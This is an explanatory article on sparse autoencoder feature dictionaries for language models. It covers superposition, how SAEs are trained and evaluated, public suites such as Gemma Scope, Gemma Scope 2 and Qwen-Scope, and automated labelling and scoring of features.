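# Sparse autoencoder feature dictionaries as searchable and editable units of language models

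## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector, the list of numbers the larger network produces at some point in its computation, as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands or millions. A feature is one of these directions together with how strongly it is active on a given piece of text. An SAE's features form its feature dictionary. Most research is on language models, where many features appear to match things a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour.

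### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the last vector into a prediction of the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of what happens in between. In a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, each block of layers has an attention layer, which copies information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token's vector by itself. Both layers take their input from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

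An activation vector therefore belongs to one token at one layer, and can carry information only from the text up to and including that token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". In both sentences, the model has received only "The bar" when it processes "bar", so the vector is the same, and no method that uses only that vector can determine whether "bar" means a pub or a rod.

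The residual stream has few dimensions, or numbers per token, for the amount of information it carries. It has 512 in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In large models it can have tens of thousands. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many.

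### Why single neurons make poor units

Few neurons in language models seem to have a single clear role, which makes it hard to understand these models one neuron at a time. A neuron here is one entry of a layer's vector after an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Some neurons in image models have a clear role, such as detecting curves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells an observer very little about the input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

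The residual stream has no neurons in this sense. No activation function acts on it, so nothing ties its contents to individual positions in the list. One could rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the weights of all the layers to match, which would change the numbers in the stream but not the model's behavior. If the stream has meaningful parts, they are therefore more likely to be directions that run across many positions than single positions.

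### The superposition hypothesis

A common explanation for mixed neurons rests on two assumptions. One is the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space and the property's strength as the distance along that direction. An activation vector is then a weighted sum of the directions for the properties present. Older work on word vectors gave this idea some support. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

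The other assumption is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, properties interfere, and each one also registers faintly along its neighbours' directions. If each property is rare, two neighbours are seldom present together, so interference stays low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

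In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more properties than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the properties were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon.

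The same authors warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the status of the idea has not changed much since. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition among its core hypotheses. Mixed neurons, which respond to several properties, do not prove superposition, because they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one property, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two properties, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore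 favours the mixed neuron even though there is no superposition.

The linear assumption remains contested, as Jørgensen and Hansen note. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether single directions are the right way to describe features. This matters for SAEs because an SAE can only return a sum of directions, and it will return one for any activations it receives, whether or not the model works that way.

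### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, finding those directions is a standard problem called sparse dictionary learning, which an SAE solves approximately. Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record its activation vectors at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They then train the SAE on these vectors, without changing the language model or specifying which directions the SAE should find.

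The encoder turns an activation vector **x**, with *n* numbers, into a list **f** of *M* feature activations, where *M* is usually much larger than *n*:

**f** = ReLU(E**x** + **b**)

Each row of the matrix E belongs to one feature. The encoder multiplies that row with **x**, adds the feature's bias from **b**, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

**x̂** = **c** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + f_M **d**_M

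Here **c** is a constant vector and **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded vectors:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is an L1 sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with so many spare directions could copy its input using almost any mixture of them, and the mixture would explain nothing.

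An SAE could lower the penalty in this formula without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing all directions at length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

The encoder and decoder need not use the same directions. Cunningham and colleagues tied them together, partly to avoid ambiguity about which one defines the feature, but many later SAEs learn them separately. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that most researchers then define a feature by its decoder direction because an encoder row, to detect a feature well, also has to cancel out whatever else is in the vector, so it need not resemble what it detects.

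Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger dictionary learning algorithms before settling on an SAE. They wanted a method that could handle billions of vectors, and they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure that the language model itself cannot access. Recovering a sparse list exactly from a shorter vector is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and a network layer is certainly not doing it. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to recover structure should be similar.

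Two figures describe the result. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The reconstruction error, **x** − **x̂**, is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and researchers often report it as the share of variance left unexplained. A larger λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 features active per token and explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

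The L1 penalty penalizes the strength of each feature as well as its presence, so it shrinks activations below their proper size, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out. Newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active features more directly. They include the JumpReLU SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*.

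### A worked example

In a simple example, a model's activation vectors have two numbers, and the SAE has three features and a constant **c** of zero. The encoder maps the activation vector (3.5, 3.2) to feature activations of 1, 0 and 4.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Dot product with the vector | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.5 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
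| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.66 | 4 | (2.4, 3.2) |

The contributions add up to the reconstruction, (3.4, 3.2). The error is (0.1, 0), and its squared length is 0.01. Two features are active on this token.

The dot products show interference. The vector points partly along all three directions, so the dot products alone would suggest that all three features are present. The encoder has to filter out this interference. For feature 1, it could use the row (1, −0.75) and a bias of −0.1, which gives 3.5 − 2.4 − 0.1 = 1. The −0.75 exactly cancels feature 3's contribution to the first position, and it makes the encoder row quite different from the decoder direction (1, 0).

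Activations of 1.1 on feature 1 and 4 on feature 3 would rebuild the vector with no error, and so would 3.5 on feature 1 and 3.2 on feature 2. With λ at 0.2, the original answer has a loss of 0.01 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.01, while the exact answers have losses of 1.02 with features 1 and 3 and 1.34 with features 1 and 2. The L1 penalty therefore gives the slightly wrong reconstruction the lowest loss, which is the shrinkage that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. A penalty on the number of active features would instead give the exact answers a lower loss, because all three answers use two features and only the original has any error.

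The features "in" a vector depend not only on the vector itself but also on the penalty and on the directions the SAE has learned from all the other vectors in its training data. Direction 3 will be in the dictionary only if many of those vectors lie along it. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, which is a separate goal from recovering the structure that a model really uses. Researchers can check for that structure in artificial data, but in a language model the true structure is unknown.

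### Origin of the method

Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied dictionary learning to all the layers of BERT, an early transformer, and followed how the model separates the senses of a word like "left" from one layer to the next. In 2022 the toy-model paper proposed dictionary learning as one of several ways to deal with superposition. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia models and found that the features scored higher than the model's raw dimensions on an automated measure of how easy they were to explain. In October Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features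 in detail. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were active on none of 10 million sampled tokens.

### Features and concepts

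The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature, which has caused some confusion. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses it for something that the network itself represents. Its working definition is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though the paper admits that this is slightly circular. It rejects the broader definition of a feature as any function of the input, because "cat plus car" does not seem to be a feature in the way that "cat" and "car" do. It also doesn't require that humans understand a feature, since a network might discover something that we have no word for. Later papers use "feature" for the units that an SAE learns, which Lieberum and colleagues call "latents" to distinguish the two meanings.

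An SAE feature consists of an encoder row with its bias and a decoder direction. It exists as soon as training ends, and anyone can compute how active it is on any token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept, by contrast, as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, expressed in natural language, such as "mentions baseball". They call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Whether a given feature meets this definition has to be tested empirically, and often it does so only roughly.

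Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that is active almost entirely on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the model's prediction of a following "s". The feature is not active on every apostrophe, and the same dictionary has separate features for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", so this one covers only part of the concept of an apostrophe. Another feature in their work was described as "the number '5'", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns, so it does not correspond to a single concept.

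More fundamentally, it is unclear whether models in some real sense consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic, though they thought that finding similar features in different models suggests features have some existence beyond any one model.

The safest way to use a dictionary is to follow Lamsiyah and colleagues and treat any description of a feature as a hypothesis that should predict the feature's activity on new text and distinguish it from similar features. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. The feature also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions, and whether those count as mistakes depends on the threshold for calling it active.

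## How is a public feature dictionary such as Gemma Scope made?

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries on the model because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Anyone can train an SAE on an open model, but training a full set for every layer takes a lot of computing power. At the end of July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free suite of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. To make it, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. Researchers made Gemma Scope and other suites in much the same way: they chose a place in the model, recorded activations there, trained the SAEs, checked them and published them.

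### Recording the activations

Each SAE in the suite is trained on activations from one site in one model. The Gemma Scope team used three sites in each transformer block, which most papers call a layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after the MLP layer. Other teams have picked a single site. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it specializes in predicting the next token.

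The team then runs text through the model and saves the activation vectors. Lieberum and colleagues used text similar to the training data for Google's first Gemma models, and left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Eight billion vectors from one site in one layer of the 9B model (9 billion parameters) fill about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the whole project took about 20,000 tebibytes. Recomputing the vectors for each SAE would avoid the need for this storage, but the team calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

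The vectors also need rescaling, because their typical length can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The team divided each site's vectors by a constant that makes their average squared length 1, so that the same training settings work for almost every layer and site. After training, they built this constant into the SAE's weights, so users can feed in the model's activations without rescaling them.

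### Three ways to make activations sparse

The worked example above showed that an L1 penalty shrinks activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why an SAE with a ReLU has trouble avoiding this shrinkage. Interference can make a feature's raw score, the number that goes into the ReLU, slightly positive even when the feature is absent. The ReLU lets these small scores through, so too many features are active. Lowering the bias removes these false activations, but it also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount.

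Their solution, which Gemma Scope uses, is to replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU. This function has a threshold θ, which training sets separately for each feature:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, which keeps the K highest scores on each token and sets the others to zero. The table compares these methods on five features with made-up scores. Only the features scoring 4.0 and 1.2 are really present.

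| Raw score | ReLU | ReLU with bias lowered by 0.6 | JumpReLU with θ = 0.6 | TopK with K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain ReLU activates two features too many. Lowering the bias removes them, but also halves the activation of the weaker of the two genuine features. The JumpReLU keeps both genuine features at full strength. TopK does too, but it also includes a third feature because K is 3, and it would drop two on a token with five genuine features.

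The training losses differ as well. A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, since K already fixes the number of active features, so its loss is just the squared reconstruction error. A JumpReLU SAE has a penalty on L0:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of active features)

An active feature adds λ to the loss whether it is weak or strong, so the penalty no longer pushes activations down. The threshold θ is hard to train because training follows the slope of the loss, and for any single token a tiny change in θ almost always changes nothing, so the slope is zero. Averaged over many tokens, however, raising θ switches off a few borderline activations and changes the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average slope from tokens whose scores lie in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises if the borderline activations reduce the squared error by less than λ on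 average, and falls if they reduce it by more. The penalty affects only the thresholds, and all the other parameters are trained only to reduce the squared error.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same L0, and often slightly better. They consistently beat Gated SAEs, an earlier design that also separates whether a feature is active from how strong it is. Five people who rated 405 features found the three designs about equally interpretable. The inventors of the JumpReLU SAE ran these tests on only one model, though they mention very similar preliminary results on the Pythia models. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the features in these dictionaries.

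### Training the SAEs

Training an SAE with 131,000 features on 8 billion vectors takes about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Lieberum and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 vectors, and each batch took 45 milliseconds. Much of the engineering went into loading vectors from disk fast enough, since training a single SAE requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. The team built shared servers so that several SAEs could train on the same stream of data.

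Many features in a large dictionary can also go dead, meaning they stop activating. Gao and colleagues found that this happened to up to 90% of features if they did nothing to prevent it. To keep features active, they started each encoder row as a copy of the feature's decoder direction and added a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of the 16 million features in their GPT-4 dictionary ended up dead. Gemma Scope's encoders start the same way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs have few dead features even without the extra loss term.

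### Checking the reconstruction

One common check is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 when the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly and 1 when it does no better than always using the average activation vector.

A small error can still matter a great deal if the model relies on the missing part. Researchers therefore also run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and measure the increase in its usual training loss, called the delta loss. The training loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A delta loss of 0.1 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than it does with the real activations.

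Lieberum and colleagues measured both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. They plotted the delta loss against L0 for each kind of SAE, because there is no single figure for the suite. The delta loss falls as more features are active, and at the same L0 it is lower for wider SAEs, which have more features. SAEs on the residual stream raise the loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, even though their FVU is similar. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because later layers depend on the whole residual stream, while a single MLP or attention layer adds only a small part of it.

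Fidelity also depends on the text. Of the datasets the team tried, delta loss was lowest on mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The team suspects the Europarl loss was high because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Anyone studying other languages should therefore measure the loss on their own text first.

It is hard to tell whether a given delta loss is good. Some papers compare it with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and on this measure the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of the loss. But zeroing the residual stream harms a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model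 trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The FVU can also flatter an SAE, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, have shown. Language models produce extremely large values at a few positions in the activation vectors of certain tokens. As a result, most of the variance can lie along a single direction, and an SAE that reconstructs this direction gets a low FVU however badly it does on the rest. If the direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then:

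FVU outside the main direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − *w*)

For the paper's own SAEs on Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is about 0.999. These SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem for some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Even a low reconstruction error would not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could have a direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active feature per token, but its features would reveal no structure in the activations.

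### Gemma Scope

The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the features to overlap. Each combination of model, layer, site and width has several versions with different L0, which brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers and sites | Number of features per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | All 26 layers, all three sites | 16,000 and 65,000; up to 1 million for the residual stream at a few layers |
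| 9B base | All 42 layers, all three sites | 16,000 and 131,000; up to 1 million for the residual stream at a few layers |
| 27B base | Residual stream at 3 of 46 layers | 131,000 |
| 9B chat | Residual stream at 3 of 42 layers | 16,000 and 131,000 |

The smallest SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million features on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion.

### Do base-model SAEs work on chat models?

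Gemma Scope's SAEs are mostly for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Most people use chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. To test whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on a chat model, Lieberum and colleagues had the Gemma 2 9B chat model write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on each model. The base-model SAEs increased the loss almost as little as the chat-model SAEs did.

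The gap in FVU was larger. The authors speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. The new features would then increase the reconstruction error but barely affect the loss. If so, a base-model dictionary is good enough for many purposes but could lack the features most relevant to studying refusals, for example.

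The comparison may also have made transfer look better than it is, because the chat SAEs were trained on ordinary pretraining documents with the chat model's formatting added around them. SAEs trained on real conversations might have had a bigger advantage.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025, although the company's researchers had by then made basic SAE research a lower priority. The release covers all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

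For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did use conversations to train the chat SAEs this time. They started from the base-model SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' own responses to prompts from two public datasets. They kept the JumpReLU but changed the penalty, which now grows with the square of the difference between the number of active features and a chosen target. A second penalty on features that are active too often removed all features active on more than 10% of tokens. They also used Matryoshka training, which is meant to make wide dictionaries divide concepts more sensibly.

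The suite also contains three relatives of the SAE, mainly for tracing how a model computes something over several steps:

- A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and uses sparse features to predict the layer's output, so its features describe what the layer does rather than what a vector contains.
- A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers at once. Those in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers, and each feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones.
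- A cross-layer transcoder does for all of a model's MLP layers together what a transcoder does for one. The suite has these only for the two smallest sizes.

McDougall and colleagues again plot fidelity as curves. More active features and wider dictionaries improve reconstruction but have little effect on how interpretable the features are in an automated test. SAEs on the residual stream still raise the loss more than those at the other two sites. In an outside check, Delisle and Tan found that Gemma Scope 2's FVU outside the main direction is about 2.1 times its total FVU. By their formula, this would mean this one direction holds roughly half of the variance. The distortion is much milder than in their Qwen SAEs, but an SAE with a reported FVU of 0.1 would still leave about 21% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

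### Other public suites

Several other groups have published large suites. Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The interpretability company Goodfire has released SAEs for Llama models. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, published *Qwen-Scope* (2026) in May. In June, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a suite for the chat versions of Qwen3.

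| Suite | Models | Sites | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | Private |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders | Private, apart from the chat prompts |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Private |
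| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 chat models | Residual stream, attention, MLP | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

Private training text means that outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly, which limits how well they can check a suite.

*Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, six of them base models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per SAE. The SAEs use TopK with K set to 50 or 100, and almost all have a negligible number of dead features. During training, the team discarded activation vectors of extreme length, which occurred most often at the first token of a text in two of the Qwen3 models. These suites are often larger than the models they were trained on. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each layer's SAE has about 65,000 features. Each feature has an encoder row and a decoder direction, both made up of 4,096 numbers. This adds up to 19 billion numbers for one value of K, more than twice as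 many as in the model.

### What a user downloads

The suites are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Users pick a folder for the model and site, then one SAE within it. In the original Gemma Scope, the path to the SAE used in the online demo ends in "layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71". The download page for the 4B chat model in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* shows how to load an SAE with a few lines of Python and an identifier such as "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". The download contains the SAE's encoder, thresholds and decoder, but users also need a copy of the language model to run them on.

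Gemma Scope 2 offers the widest choice of SAEs at four layers of each model, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. At each of these layers, the SAEs for the residual stream come in four widths, from 16,000 to a million features, and three L0 settings. This gives twelve possible dictionaries for the same activations, each with its own list of features.

The layer determines which information the dictionary can capture. The width affects how specific the features are, because a broad feature in a narrow dictionary often splits into several specialized ones in a wider one. Gao and colleagues found that with a higher L0, meaning more active features, simple patterns of tokens explained the features less well. But single features matched known properties of text, such as its sentiment, better, and removing a feature affected fewer of the model's predictions. Both advantages disappeared when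 L0 came close to the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

For most purposes, Google recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's post about the release, also recommends a medium L0 and the larger of these widths, but suggests transcoders on all layers for tracing computations. The highest L0 setting starts at 60 on one of these pages and at 90 on the other. The configuration file that comes with each SAE gives the exact value.

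The features are numbered, but feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular connection to feature 500 in another, even at the same layer. A reference to a feature therefore has to include the model, layer, site, width and L0 as well as the number.

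## How are features named, and how is the feature for a given concept found?

The features in a downloaded dictionary have numbers but no names. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing and testing features, covers 50 million features and other directions, far more than people could examine by hand. Researchers therefore have language models write short labels for the features. Someone who starts with a concept has to work in the other direction and find which features, if any, match it.

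### Writing a label

Automatic labelling of this kind began in 2023, when researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and released their code as a library called delphi. Their pipeline runs text through the language model and the SAE, records where each feature is active, and has another language model, the explainer, write a label.

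For each feature, the explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) received 40 passages of 32 tokens, drawn from 10 million tokens of public training text. Each passage had its active tokens marked and came with a list of how active the feature was on each of them. One feature was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer labelled it as words for movement or change that often indicate a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

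The label depends heavily on which passages the explainer gets. Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations are often too narrow. One such label described buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, but passages from the feature's whole range of activations showed that it was also active on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Sampling from the whole range gave better labels on average, but it can also hide the pattern. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a label about food and leftovers, which worked well on new text, while the wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which was barely better than guessing.

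The source of the text also affects how many features can be labeled. About 15% of the features in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,000 features were never active in those 10 million tokens, so the explainer had nothing to describe. With the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAE's training text, this share fell to 1%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew five random samples of 10 passages from each feature's 100 strongest, produced a separate label from each sample, and found that choices like these dominate the variance in label scores. The scores of two dictionaries are therefore comparable only if the same pipeline produced both sets of scores.

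### Scoring a label

Paulo and colleagues score a label by how well another language model, the scorer, can use it to predict where the feature is active in new passages. In their main tests, the scorer judged 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not, so guessing would give a score of about 0.5. The table shows four of their scores, with the cost of using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for all but the embedding score. The last column gives each score's rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

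| Score | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation on every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Embedding | Compare a vector for the label with a vector for the passage | $50 | 0.32 |

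Scoring costs much more than labelling. At these prices, detection scoring for a million features would cost almost 30 times as much as writing the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 on labels for 540 features and $45 on scoring them.

Differences between a label's scores can be informative. One label in Paulo and colleagues' study described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identified the right kind of token. It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs appear in many passages, and the label did not specify which of those passages activate the feature.

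The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for random labels. Most labels therefore contain real information, but because most features are rarely active, a scorer with 75% accuracy would still pick out many more inactive passages than active ones. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and a scorer with the label is right 75% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 75 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick out almost 25,000 inactive ones.

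Some tests also contain clues unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of a GPT-2 dictionary. The active passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. The language models that had read the labels scored 0.838, while a simple rule scored 0.979 by answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked.

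Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead in random places, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only about half of the tests. The language models also do not seem to have relied on the clue, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The stored scores may therefore be roughly right, but a high score on such a test does not by itself show that the label is good.

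Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the label, and checking that the score drops sharply when the labels are shuffled between features. In passages cut at random places, the predictions of an open model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.194 with the actual activations when it was given the right labels, and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The right labels improved the predictions but left most of the variation in activations unexplained.

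### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

All the labels so far describe the text that activates a feature, but they may not describe what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. They also found that features with low fuzzing scores tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe.

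Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways to write labels from these effects. VocabProj applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, directly to the feature's decoder direction **d**:

**w** = W_U LayerNorm(**d**)

One method applies LayerNorm, the model's last rescaling step, to the feature's vector and multiplies the result by W_U, the matrix that produces token scores. An explainer model writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This takes one matrix multiplication per feature and no input text. TokenChange instead clamps the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 short random texts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change the most.

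The labels were tested against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on output. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active on average on the first five. In the output test, the model being studied wrote text with the feature clamped to a high value, and again with each of two random features clamped instead. A judge model then tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

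For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels from activating text passed the output test for 49.2% of features, compared with 56.5% for labels from VocabProj and 54.9% for labels from TokenChange, the two output methods. On the input test, labels from activating text did better, but labels from the two output methods combined were only 3.5 percentage points behind. Combining activating text with output tokens worked best overall and raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%, even though that test covers only what activates the feature.

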